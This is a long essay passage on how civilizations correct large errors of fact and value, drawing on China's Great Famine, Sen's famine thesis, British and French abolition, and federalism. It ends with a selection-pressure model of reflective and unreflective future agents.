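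The healer could pay the scholar to experiment only on minds that cannot suffer. The scholar would lose a little knowledge but could use the payment to gain more elsewhere. The two might also build what Forethought calls a "hybrid good", which serves both values with the same resources. For example, a society whose members are both blissful and wise would please those who care only about bliss and those who care mainly about wisdom. In the summary, MacAskill says the most likely way to get close to the best possible future is partial agreement combined with trade. He expects advanced AI to make it easier to find bargains and enforce contracts.

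Trade works best when the parties want different things. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, environmentalists want to preserve the Earth's ecosystems and utilitarians want to fill distant galaxies with joy, so both can have most of what they want. Forethought expects much smaller gains when every party always wants more of the same resources. It adds that two groups who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, since nobody can devote the same act of worship to both gods. The scholar would like to turn every galaxy into laboratories, but the healer might ask for little once the suffering has stopped, so they should be able to strike a bargain.

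The scholar's indifference could also let it coerce the healer without war, by threatening to create millions of suffering minds unless the healer hands over its resources. The technology that makes promises binding would make such threats credible. Forethought warns that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy much of the future's value, if bad outcomes matter more than good ones or take fewer resources to produce. The healer might be better off if the scholar had never learned what the healer cares about.

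Even a fair bargain doesn't change the scholar's values. The scholar still gives suffering no weight and holds back only because it is paid to. The small minds have nothing to trade, so their protection depends on another agent that cares about them and can afford to pay. If the healer ran out of money, the experiments would start again.

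## How centralised and divided states have dealt with large policy errors

The scholar and the healer disagreed about whether suffering matters, but there is usually no such disagreement in a famine. Nearly every government would prefer its people to eat, and the people know that something is wrong and can say so. Famines are therefore among the easiest large errors to correct, and a state that takes years to correct one will probably do worse with errors that nobody in power minds.

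### The grain quotas behind China's Great Famine

In 1958 Mao Zedong, the leader of the Chinese Communist Party, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China quickly. Peasants had to join communes, which stored the harvest and served it in communal kitchens. The government banned private trade in grain and stopped peasants from moving away, so when a commune's grain ran out, only the state could help. Estimates of the deaths in the famine of 1959 to 1961 range from 16.5 to 45 million.

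Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) find in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that China as a whole still had enough food after the bad harvest of 1959. After the state had taken its share, the countryside kept about 2,300 calories per person per day, compared with a minimum for survival of about 800, averaged over all ages. Some places must therefore have had far less than others. During the famine, death rates were higher where people grew more food per head, which was not the case in other years.

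Meng and colleagues explain this by the way the state collected grain. It took a larger share from productive regions and fixed the amounts in advance, based on past harvests. Suppose officials expect one region to grow 400 kilograms of grain per person and another 250, and want to leave each with 200. They set quotas of 200 and 50. If both harvests are a fifth smaller than expected, at 320 and 200, and the quotas stay the same, the productive region keeps 120 kilograms per person and the other keeps 150. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism caused 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths.

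Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in a preliminary draft titled *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, doubt that China's grain quota system was so rigid. When floods hit Hubei province in 1954, the government cut the province's quota from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent it grain from elsewhere. Quotas followed harvests in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. Fan and colleagues conclude that the central government could have adjusted quotas but did not, because it believed the harvests were good. Meng and colleagues also blame poor communication, so the dispute is largely over whether news travelled too slowly or officials falsified it.

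### Where correction broke down

Provincial officials knew that peasants were starving, as Fan and colleagues infer from what the officials did with their grain. A province could sell some of the grain it had collected back to its villages without the central government seeing the figures, and by 1959 the provinces with the worst famine were selling back more. The central government decided how much grain left each province, and it did not favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961.

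China's leaders had been reading exaggerated harvest reports. In June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a record wheat harvest, and officials elsewhere competed to beat it. By September a claimed rice yield in Guangdong had reached about 450 tonnes a hectare, dozens of times what a good modern farm produces. Fan and colleagues list 22 provinces that overstated their grain output that year, by between 13 per cent (Jilin) and 308 per cent (Shandong).

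China's leaders knew that officials exaggerated and tried to allow for it. In November 1958 the vice-premier in charge of agriculture discounted the reports and estimated the harvest at 425 million tonnes, or 375 million at worst. The true figure was about 200 million. The leaders could not subtract the exaggeration, as the statistical program did with the AI models' messages, because the size of the exaggeration kept changing as officials tried to outdo one another. The government expected a surplus and cut the area sown with grain by about a tenth in 1959.

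The leaders had no other way to learn that they were wrong. With the markets closed, rising prices could not reveal a shortage, and the newspapers reported record harvests. The director of the National Bureau of Statistics advised his provincial directors to report whatever pleased their local leaders, but to keep the true figures in case the central government asked for them later.

Challenging Mao's economic policy was dangerous. In 1958 Mao had forced two senior colleagues, Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, to confess to excessive caution, and the cautious leader of Henan had lost his post. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a long letter criticising the Great Leap Forward and the false harvest reports. After Mao purged him, frightened officials went on reporting high yields. Even Peng's letter did not mention starvation. In Xinyang, a prefecture of Henan, at least a million people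 died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders concealed the deaths and stopped refugees from leaving. Mao heard about it in October 1960.

Ambition may have done as much harm as fear. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who ranked just below them and had more to gain from promotion. The alternates took more grain, and rank alone seemed to account for about 17 per cent of the excess death rate. That result is now in doubt because the journal that published it, the American Political Science Review, warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that errors might make the core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable. *The Emperror Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) had already repeated the comparison for officials ranked close to the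 dividing line, and again found that the two groups collected different amounts of grain.

China's central government changed course only after most of the victims had died. It exported almost 7 million tonnes of grain in 1959 and 1960, while its granaries held 16.5 million more. After the famine in Xinyang, Mao asked his security guards to visit their home villages and report what they saw, which suggests that he no longer trusted his colleagues. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months of early 1961 in his home province and learned how severe the famine was. The government then imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain in a year, lowered the quotas and sent millions of workers back to the farms. Fan and colleagues estimate that deaths fell from about 10 million in 1960 to about 2 million in 1961, although the countryside had even less food on average. Once its leaders accepted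 that there was a famine, a single authority could relieve the whole country within months.

The policy change lasted. The state's share of the harvest fell from nearly 30 per cent in 1960 to about 10 per cent by 1965 and stayed below 20 per cent for two decades. China had no further famine. But the government played down the death toll and blamed the weather and corrupt local officials, and critics were no safer than before. Mao lost influence to Liu after 1962 and began the Cultural Revolution in 1966, partly to remove him.

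How much Mao knew, and when, is disputed. If he knew about the deaths and accepted them for the sake of industry, the error lay in his values, and honest reports would have saved nobody. Fan and colleagues think this unlikely, because peasants were the party's main support and Mao eventually abandoned the policies. Their best evidence is that less land was sown. Even a ruler who did not care about the deaths would have wanted grain for the cities and export, so he would probably not have had less planted if he had known the harvest was failing. Still, Mao had promoted officials who brought good news and punished those who urged caution, so his ignorance was partly his own doing.

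### Sen on famine and democracy

The economist Amartya Sen generalised from cases like this one, claiming in *Development as Freedom* (1999) and earlier writings that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. He argued that famines usually threaten a small part of the population, and that a government that wants to prevent one can generally do so by giving those people work or income. Rulers do not go hungry themselves, so elections and newspapers have to give them a reason to act. Newspapers also provide the information that Mao lacked. Sen contrasted the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed between two and three million people under British rule, with independent India, which has had bad harvests but nothing on that scale.

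Critics have offered several counterexamples to Amartya Sen's claim that famines do not occur in functioning democracies. Bihar, a state in democratic India, suffered a severe drought in 1966 and 1967, and historians disagree about how many people died. In Sudan, a famine killed a very large number of people in the war-torn south in 1988, when the country had an elected government. Niger's elected president played down a food crisis in 2005 while children were dying of malnutrition. Sen's defenders reply that these were not really famines, or that the countries were not functioning democracies. Some of these replies are reasonable, but if a famine is enough to show that a democracy was not functioning, the claim is true by definition and has no predictive value.

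China has avoided famine since 1962 without becoming a democracy, which also weakens the comparison. Alex de Waal, who studies famines, argued in *Famine Crimes* (1997) that protection comes from a "political contract", in which people expect their rulers to prevent famine and can punish those who fail. Elections help to sustain such a contract but do not guarantee it. The Sudanese government, for example, was fighting a war in the south and had little to fear from voters there.

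Sen himself pointed out a limit to what a free press can do. He and Jean Drèze estimated that chronic undernourishment and poor health care kept India's everyday death rate above China's, and that the difference amounted to more deaths every eight years than the whole Chinese famine caused. The press reports a famine as news, but chronic hunger is ordinary, and governments can win elections despite it. The suffering of the small minds would probably resemble chronic hunger in that it would go on every day, and those minds would have no vote.

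### How a centralised state can learn

China's later reforms are strong evidence that a centralised state can correct itself. In September 1979 a party document prohibited production teams, the village-sized units of collective farming, from dividing their land among households. Some did it in secret, and about 1 per cent of teams had divided their land by the end of that year. By the end of 1983 the share was 97.8 per cent, according to an article in Made in China Journal. Provincial leaders who remembered the purges watched what other provinces did before ordering the change themselves. Harvests rose in 1982 and 1983, which helped the new system last.

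Some local governments resisted household farming. Monthly Review, a socialist magazine critical of the reform, reports that Shanghai announced in 1980 that it would keep its collectives, but gave them up in 1982, once household farming was national policy. Beijing gave way the same year, after the party's national secretary criticised its officials. Local leaders' readiness to follow the centre had also spread the communes in 1958, so a disastrous policy spread as fast as a good one.

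*Experimentation under Hierarchy* (Heilmann 2008) describes a more deliberate method, in which local officials try out a new policy and the central government decides whether to extend it to the rest of the country. Heilmann studied the reform of state-owned firms, where powerful interests opposed any real change. From 1978 to the mid-1990s, repeated trials changed bonuses and management but left the firms' privileges alone. Judged by efficiency, much of this was waste. But Heilmann argues that the trials changed how managers and officials thought, and so weakened an ideology that nobody could have attacked directly. Of the cases here, these trials come closest to correcting a value.

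As in 1958, ambitious local officials had reason to make the policies they were testing look successful. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) collected 633 policy experiments begun between 1980 and 2020. About 54 per cent became national policy, so the central government was willing to drop many of the ideas it tried. But about 81 per cent of the experiments took place in areas richer than the rest, and local governments spent almost 5 per cent more than usual on the policies they were testing, an increase they did not maintain after the policies went nationwide. The central government was also more likely to adopt a policy if a trial area happened to receive a windfall from land sales, which had nothing to do with the policy's merits. Wang and Yang still conclude in the 2025 published version that the central government does not fully allow for these distortions.

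Local initiative also depends on the centre continuing to reward it. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced Chinese policies through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020 and found that about 80 per cent of new ideas began with local governments. Before 2013, officials who innovated more had better chances of promotion. After 2013 they lost that advantage, and officials who carried out central orders quickly and thoroughly gained a similar one. Local governments also copied central documents word for word twice as often, and some provinces with little wind built wind farms because the centre had asked for them. Luo and colleagues estimate that industrial policies imposed from above suited local conditions 18 to 22 per cent less well, and that the costs of centralisation were more than four times its benefits.

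The trials may have survived this change. By Wang and Yang's count, new experiments peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020. But *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* argues that experimentation has not necessarily declined, because the centre now requires local governments to experiment. Required trials might still test a policy's details, but an official who experiments on orders is less likely to try something the centre has forbidden, as the first household farmers did.

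Luo and colleagues also found that cities copied one another less when their leaders were competing for the same promotions. When the official who had invented a policy left office, other places' adoption of it fell by about 40 per cent. Independent units can therefore generate many solutions and still fail to share them. A central government helps partly because it has less reason to care whose idea a policy was.

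### How much depends on the leader

The Chinese economy grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent a year after his death in 1976. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) examined whether such contrasts are coincidence. Leaders often lose power because the economy is doing badly, so comparing growth before and after all changes of leader would be misleading. Jones and Olken therefore studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They compared growth in the five years before and after each death, and tested whether it had changed, up or down, by more than was normal for that country.

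"Do Leaders Matter?" (Jones and Olken, 2005) examined whether economic growth changed after national leaders died in office of natural causes or in accidents. It found a change after the deaths of autocrats but no detectable change after the deaths of democratic leaders. It estimated that an autocrat one standard deviation better than average, which means better than about five in six, adds about 2.1 percentage points to annual growth. Among autocracies, the effect appeared only in countries without political parties, which suggests that colleagues can restrain a ruler who doesn't answer to voters. Mao had a party, but by 1958 few of its members dared to contradict him.

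Jones and Olken's result shows that growth depends more on who is in charge under autocracy than under democracy, not that autocrats are worse for growth on average. Growth tended to rise slightly when autocrats died and to fall slightly when democratic leaders did, but chance could explain the difference. Almeida and Ferreira (2002) and Mobarak (2005) compared growth rates directly and also found more variation under autocracy. Jones and Olken's test could miss the influence of democratic leaders if each successor tends to resemble the last, although that resemblance would also limit how far one bad leader could take a country off course.

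It is also hard to tell a good ruler from a lucky one. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated each leader's effect on growth separately and found that only a few effects were statistically significant. A civilization that chose a single ruler might therefore be unable to tell whether it had chosen well, even by a measure as simple as economic growth.

Wide variation in how well rulers govern does less harm when there are many countries and rulers die. Some countries get a Mao while others do better, and no ruler lasts more than a few decades. A singleton whose artificial ruler never died would have only one chance to get a good one. In some of these countries, the deaths that Jones and Olken used as a natural experiment also ended a bad policy.

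### The number of states and the freedom to criticise

Sen's comparison and Jones and Olken's are both about how a state governs itself, not how many states there are. The Soviet Union, China and North Korea were separate states, each free to learn from the others, yet each had a catastrophic famine under central planning, in 1932, 1959 and the 1990s. Meng and colleagues calculate that more than 60 per cent of twentieth-century famine deaths occurred in economies without markets. China's leaders might have taken the Soviet famine as a warning, but the Soviet government had denied that it happened. Three powers that share a doctrine and hide their failures are little better than one at correcting errors, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

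India had one national government for hundreds of millions of people, and its newspapers and opposition parties could report hunger wherever it appeared. Freedom to criticise within a state seems to have protected people from famine better than a large number of independent states did.

Rivalry between states helped to cause the Chinese disaster. After the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev promised to overtake the United States within fifteen years, Mao announced in Moscow in 1957 that China would overtake Britain in the same time. He then had less patience with colleagues who thought his plans too ambitious.

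But the existence of other states also helped China recover. In 1961 it could buy grain from countries that had not made the same mistake. Heilmann attributes the broad reform of state firms, when it finally came, to outside pressure, including the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s and the negotiations over China's entry to the World Trade Organization. Years of trials had prepared officials for the change but had not brought it about.

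No government has ever ruled the whole world, so there is no historical example of a free singleton to compare with these cases. Every democracy on Sen's list also had neighbours to learn from, foreign reporters who could embarrass its government, and other countries that could sell it food. A world republic with a free press would still have its own critics, but if its policies ruined harvests everywhere at once, there would be no other country to supply food.

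## How separate states corrected slavery and persecution

Slavery and religious persecution are among the largest errors of value that states have corrected, and the states that corrected them existed alongside many other states. A famine gives nearly every government a reason to change course, but these errors often did not, because a slave colony could make its owners rich and a king who burned heretics could keep his throne.

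Bostrom lists five things that limit the damage when one state among many goes wrong. Rivals may overtake it, other states may invade or intervene, its people may leave, knowledge may arrive from abroad, and more successful neighbours may inspire reform or revolution. But his examples of how a state goes wrong are stagnation and a ruinous economic system, and a state with cruel values may have neither problem.

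### What pressure from other states rewards

A state can overtake its rivals through anything that makes it grow faster, including slavery. When Britain began to correct its error by banning its slave trade in 1807, its colonies produced more than half of the world's sugar. Kaufmann and Pape report in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that over the next thirty-five years, sugar output in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25 per cent, while output in the competing slave economies rose by more than 210 per cent. Those economies overtook Britain in sugar production.

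Intervention spreads the values of whoever is strong enough to intervene. French troops restored slavery in Guadeloupe in 1802, and British warships burned slave ships in Brazilian waters in 1850.

Emigration comes closer to rewarding better values, because people tend to leave places that treat them badly. But it helps only those who can leave, and enslaved people are forbidden to leave.

Bostrom expects knowledge of technology and science to filter in, but a cruel state can adopt both without becoming kinder. Neighbours serve as models if they visibly flourish, but the British West Indies looked like an example to avoid to a Cuban planter in 1840.

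None of the five favours better values as such, so something else has to explain why so many states gave up slavery.

### How Britain turned against the slave trade

Most Britons already thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, according to Kaufmann and Pape, but hardly anyone campaigned against it before the 1780s, so the first of the four steps of correction came long before the second. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says that people commonly hear of a wrong, agree that it is terrible and go on with their day.

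Brown thinks the American Revolution opened the way to abolition. Slavery had benefited everyone in the empire except the enslaved, so nobody in power had wanted to discuss it. When the empire split, American patriots blamed British slave merchants and the British blamed American planters. Neither side did much about slavery at first, but the quarrel made it a political subject. Bostrom's list omits this way of noticing errors, in which rivals look for faults in one another, including moral ones. It works only if the audience already partly agrees that the behavior is wrong. Two powers that both ignored the small minds would gain nothing by accusing each other of it.

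The Quakers, a Protestant sect with members on both sides of the Atlantic, did much of the early organising against slavery. Brown explains that they had no fixed theology and gave dissenters more room than other churches did. Some had owned slaves since they first settled in America. When purists among them began to argue that slaveholding was un-Quaker, they could get a hearing, and giving up slaveholding became a test of membership. The Quakers took the cause to outsiders only later.

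The movement grew quickly after activists founded a national committee in London in 1787. In 1791 and 1792 campaigners sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of adult men. Most active supporters were Dissenters, members of Protestant sects outside the Church of England. They feared that God would punish the whole nation for slavery, and many took the loss of the American colonies as a sign that he had begun. They also saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church, which owned two slave plantations in Barbados, as parts of one corrupt system that oppressed them too. Almost everyone now accepts the correction they sought, even though it rested partly on a prediction of divine punishment that few people would make today.

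The three largest Dissenting sects made up only about 3.5 per cent of adults in 1807. Kaufmann and Pape argue that they won because of competition between parties inside one state, where neither of the two main parties was secure. The Tories, who usually governed, needed to look responsive to the public, and abolishing the overseas slave trade threatened them less than widening the vote at home. A coalition led by the rival Whigs banned the trade in 1807. After a reform of Parliament in 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate, and in 1833 Parliament voted to free the slaves in the West Indies. It paid their owners £20 million in compensation and made the freed people keep working as "apprentices" until another campaign ended that in 1838.

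Rivalry with France first delayed British abolition and then helped it. Revolutionary France abolished slavery, so from 1793 British conservatives suspected abolitionists of being revolutionaries, and Parliament rejected one bill after another. After Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, Britons could support abolition to show that they were morally superior to the French. Rivalry seems to have pushed British opinion away from whatever France was doing, whether it was right or wrong.

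### Haiti and France's two abolitions

Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, then the richest slave colony in the Americas, rose up in 1791. French officials there, who were also fighting Spain and Britain, declared the slaves free in 1793, partly to recruit them as soldiers. The government in Paris extended abolition to the other colonies in 1794. Here war between rival powers helped the enslaved, because each side needed their support.

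Napoleon's attempt to take back full control of Saint-Domingue failed, and in 1804 the colony became independent as Haiti. Independence protected abolition there after the government in Paris had turned against it, while slavery continued until 1848 in the colonies France still held.

Few revolts had ended this way. Brown told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on doing good with their careers, that planters controlled slaves with extreme terror, including maiming, and that Haiti's success owed much to an unusual revolutionary moment. Revolt and escape can succeed even if the oppressor's values don't improve, but only if the victims can fight or run, which the small minds probably could not do.

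Historians disagree about how much Britain contributed to France's second abolition. Brown counts France among the countries that acted because of British diplomatic or military pressure. Kaufmann and Pape treat the abolition as an independent decision that followed from the revolution of February 1848. They point out that British naval searches of French ships had caused so much anger that the two countries suspended their search agreement in 1845, and that French abolitionists were hurt by their association with Britain. The timing fits Kaufmann and Pape's account better, though French reformers had by then known of Britain's example for years.

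### Sixty years of suppressing other countries' trade

When Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, British abolitionists expected other countries to follow. They did not, and Britain spent sixty years trying to make them. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that this cost Britain an average of 1.8 per cent of national income a year, and that about 5,000 Britons died, most of them from disease. Ships, courts and diplomacy took only 0.05 per cent of national income. Most of the cost was forgone business, including 0.55 per cent from the slave trade and its supplies and 0.54 per cent from lower exports to the West Indies. By comparison, Norway, the most generous donor of foreign aid between 1975 and 1996, gave about 0.8 per cent of its national income in aid without commercial conditions.

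At the campaign's peak, more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrol. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that the patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people. Yet ships carried about 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850. The law of the sea forbade Britain to search foreign merchant ships without their governments' consent, and few governments gave it on useful terms. Slave traders avoided searches by sailing under the flag of a country that had refused, often the United States, so national independence, which protected Haiti's freedom, also protected the slave traders.

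Even after Britain had abolished slavery in its colonies, British consumers increased the demand for slave labor abroad. In 1846 Parliament stopped charging higher duties on foreign sugar, most of which was grown by slaves. Brazil and Cuba planted more sugar, and slave exports from West Africa rose to more than 78,000 a year.

Britain did more to suppress the slave trade by coercing governments than by chasing slave ships. By the middle of the century, nearly 80 per cent of transatlantic slave voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags. In June 1850 Britain fought a short undeclared war against Brazil, and within months Brazil began to enforce its own ban on the trade. Cuba followed in 1867, also under British pressure. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the end of about 80 per cent of the trade to direct British efforts.

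Scholars disagree about how much credit force deserves. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), a history of humanitarian intervention, emphasises the network of treaties that grew out of the campaign and an international consensus, from the mid-1840s onward, that slavery was a crime against humanity. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* argues that later writers have mythologised the campaign, and that liberals should learn from it to use force sparingly. But the trade had flourished for decades despite treaties, and Brazil's trade collapsed after the warships arrived.

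Britain was the strongest naval power of its time, and it spread abolition much as a singleton would. Before 1807 that same strength had served the slave trade, and British ships had carried about half of all the slaves who crossed the Atlantic. Dissenters' votes and, later, a sense that national prestige was at stake helped keep Britain committed to abolition. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that other countries' refusal to help may even have strengthened its resolve, because people wanted to prove themselves to the world. A single world government that shared Parliament's convictions could have banned the trade everywhere at once in 1807, but in 1780 it would have kept the trade legal everywhere.

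### Whether abolition could easily have failed

The philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) uses abolition as a leading example of moral change that might not have happened. According to Wyman-McCarthy's *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023), most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade at all saw it as a permanent fact of life, and nobody could have predicted how fast a small group of London activists would change that.

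MacAskill relies heavily on Brown, who told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", given how profitable slavery was. Brown knows of no slave-trading or slaveholding society that simply decided to stop. The British movement arose when the trade was at its height, and he thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century despite industrial machinery. He also says that nobody can prove or disprove any of this, and that Massachusetts and other Northern states might have acted against slavery even without the American Revolution.

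*Crooked Timber's On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill credits moral persuasion with what revolution, war and payments to slave owners achieved, and that he barely discusses Haiti. This is fair as history, but it does not make abolition any more inevitable, because the Haitian revolution was a rare success and either side can win a war.

If Brown is right that abolition was unlikely, it matters how many chances the world had. Suppose that in each of ten independent powers a reform movement has a 10 per cent chance of winning. The chance that at least one wins is then about 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in a single world state. But if only the strongest power can make the others follow, reform must win there to spread everywhere, and the chance of that is still 10 per cent. On these assumptions, dividing the world makes it much more likely that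 at least one power corrects the error, but doesn't raise the chance that all of them do.

### Slavery and segregation in the United States

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Federalism* (1964) that dividing power between central and regional governments does not make people freer. Magazinnik's lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process* (2020), summarise his case. Britain was free under a centralised government, while Brazil under Getúlio Vargas was both federal and a dictatorship. In Riker's view, federalism does not serve the majority's freedom, since local opposition can defeat a national majority, as it did over civil rights. It gives a minority the right to make policy rather than only to argue for it. In American history, the minorities that used this right most were slaveholders and, later, segregationists.

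Riker's test for when a minority should keep its own policy is whether

U + D + E ≤ 0.

U is the value of having uniform rules. D and E are the costs of central decisions and of enforcing them, written as negative numbers. If U is 5, D is −2 and E is −4, the sum is −1, so the minority keeps its policy. Enforcement costs more when people are attached to their way of life, so the slaveholders' devotion to slavery would count in favour of leaving them alone. Spillovers onto other regions raise U, but the suffering of slaves inside a state is not a spillover onto another state, so it might never enter the sum. Slavery plainly fails a simpler test in Magazinnik's summary, which is to look at which minority benefits and what comes of it.

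The legal scholar Kurt Lash (2025), in *Freedom and Federalism*, replies that federalism also sheltered opponents of slavery. Vermont's constitution of 1777 declared all men free, and by 1787 five Northern states or future states had moved against slavery. Slaveholders dominated the national government until the Civil War. Congress refused to receive antislavery petitions in the 1830s and 1840s, federal officials removed abolitionist literature from the mail, and in 1857 the Supreme Court ruled that owners could take their slaves into any national territory. Northern states could still refuse to help, and after the Supreme Court struck down Pennsylvania's law against seizing alleged runaways, free states forbade their own officials to assist slave catchers.

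*The Volokh Conspiracy's Is Federalism Tainted by Slavery and Jim Crow?* adds that a single national rule in 1787 would probably have made slavery legal everywhere, and that a single rule on race between about 1880 and 1940 would probably have been closer to the South's than to the North's. Federal segregation of the civil service and the District of Columbia supports the second claim. Millions of Black Americans moved out of the South between about 1900 and 1960. In the North they could vote, which gave Northern politicians a reason to support the civil rights laws of the 1960s. Their emigration helped to change the South because they gained votes in a federal government that had authority over it.

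The Union army and the constitutional amendment of 1865 ended slavery, after a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Shelter and migration had not ended it in the South. Some Northern emancipation laws took effect so gradually that owners had time to sell their slaves to the South, much as slave traders changed flags to avoid bans. National law later ended legal segregation. *Federalism and Civil Rights* describes federal civil rights as "born in a burst of national centralization". In *A New Progressive Federalism*, the legal scholar Heather Gerken accepts that states' rights served slavery and segregation, but argues that minorities and dissenters can now govern at the local level.

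Ending slavery depended on both separate states and a national government that could overrule them. If the slaveholders of 1840 had controlled every state, there might have been no antislavery party to win the presidency in 1860, and slavery could have survived that victory if the states had kept final authority over it. Abolition also came close to failing. Lash thinks that only well-timed military victories in 1864 kept Lincoln from losing the election to a general who promised the South acceptable terms.

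### Persecution and the choice of rulers

Victims of persecution could often leave. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that Europe's many rulers could not agree on whom to silence, so a thinker in trouble with one could move to another, who might enjoy the prestige of protecting him. René Descartes did most of his work in the Dutch Republic, and Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant, published his defence of religious toleration from Rotterdam. Scholars shared languages and wrote to one another across borders, so a book banned by one king could still find readers elsewhere. The historian Walter Scheidel similarly argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that no single authority in a divided Europe could shut innovation down. China's emperors could suppress it more easily, partly because officials rose through examinations on the Confucian classics.

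Fleeing to other states saved people and ideas, which helped others notice and argue about errors, but it did less to make persecutors stop. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in 1685, perhaps 200,000 Protestants fled France, but the monarchy did not legally recognize those who remained until 1787. Princes who took in refugees often wanted skilled workers and taxpayers, and poor peasants had less to offer. People also could not easily escape a belief that nearly all rulers shared. Catholic and Protestant governments both executed Anabaptists, who rejected infant baptism, and courts on both sides condemned supposed witches.

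Geography may explain why Europe had so many rulers. Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each about a day's walk from centre to corner, and treated each as an independent state at the start. In their simulation, states fight over border cells, and fertile cells attract more wars. If states i and j have total farm output Y<sub>i</sub> and Y<sub>j</sub>, state i wins with probability

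Y<sub>i</sub> / [(Y<sub>i</sub> + Y<sub>j</sub>)(1 + d)],

where d measures how hard the terrain and climate make conquest. Suppose the outputs are 60 and 40. On easy ground, where d is 0, the larger state wins 60 per cent of the time and the smaller 40 per cent. In mountains where d is 3, they win 15 and 10 per cent of the time, and the remaining 75 per cent of wars change nothing. The winner takes the disputed cell, and border cells can also secede.

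In simulations by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, China usually unified while Europe remained divided into medium-sized states. Mountains alone were enough to produce this difference. The distribution of good farmland was also enough, because northern China has one large fertile core and Europe has several. The model offers a reason why Europe had many powers, but it doesn't include heretics, ideas or migrants, so it provides no evidence that having many powers made Europe more tolerant or better at correcting errors. The paper takes the claimed benefits of division from Mokyr, Scheidel and other historians.

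The states in the model stay separate by fighting wars that nobody wins, which gives an idea of the harm that came with division. Europe's real wars were often about the same questions on which exiles wanted freedom to disagree. The Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618 partly as a conflict between Catholic and Protestant rulers, killed several million people, perhaps a fifth of the population of the Holy Roman Empire. The settlement that ended it gave some religious minorities more protection. This was a correction of sorts, but the rulers agreed to it largely because they were exhausted, and few of them had come to think that persecution was wrong.

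### Judging the past by present values

These changes count as corrections because people now think slavery and persecution are wrong. Those values come from the side that won, so anyone who judges by them will tend to find that history has improved. If the slaveholders had won, historians might call France's abolition of slavery in 1794 a revolutionary folly, as many British conservatives did at the time.

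Some support for the judgement against slavery comes from the enslaved rather than from the winners. Brown notes that they did whatever they could to get free, alone and together, long before there was an abolitionist movement, though he says abolitionists hardly ever asked them what they wanted. Such evidence exists only where victims can object. Brown compares slavery with eating meat, which he thinks people know is cruel but continue because that is how the world works. If he is right, nearly two hundred separate states share an error that none has corrected.

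There are also fewer independent cases than countries. Kaufmann and Pape found only one clear example of a state that made heavy sacrifices for a long time to correct a wrong abroad. Vermont, Massachusetts and Haiti abolished slavery before Britain did, but Brown's claim that no country did so independently of Britain's example or force may be nearly true after 1815. The early movements also shared books, religious networks and political ideas. Treating each country's abolition as separate evidence in favor of a divided world would therefore count much of the same evidence many times.

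## How competition changes the values that survive

British abolitionists succeeded partly by persuading people. A society's prevailing values can also change without anyone changing their mind, if agents who hold one value grow or win faster than agents who hold another. This is called selection pressure, and it gives the faster agents a rising share of the whole, whatever their merits. It can act on any difference between independent powers, including how much effort they put into finding their own mistakes.

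### What a small difference in growth can do

Suppose a successor civilization contains two groups of agents. The reflective group spends some of its resources on examining its values. It investigates whether its small minds suffer, listens to objections and sometimes gives up a profitable practice. The other group skips all this and invests what it saves. As a result, the reflective group's resources grow by 2 per cent per period and the other group's by 3 per cent, with continuous compounding. The reflective group starts with 99 per cent of everything, so the odds, meaning its resources divided by the other group's, are 99 to 1. After t periods the odds are

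99 / e<sup>0.01t</sup>.

The reflective group loses its majority after about 460 periods. After 1,000 periods, the odds have shifted against it by a factor of e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, and it holds about 0.45 per cent of the total.

The reflective group's resources have grown about 485-million-fold, and nobody has defeated it in a war or an argument. But if each group owns small minds in proportion to its wealth, more than 99 per cent of those minds now belong to agents that have never asked whether the minds suffer.

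The reflective group does this badly only because its growth is permanently slower. If it instead stopped growing for ten periods to reflect, then grew at 3 per cent like its rival, its odds would fall once, by a factor of about 1.35, and its share would stay at 98.7 per cent. Much of the disagreement about competition is over whether good values pause their holders' growth or permanently slow it.

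### Hanson's frontier and Bostrom's workers

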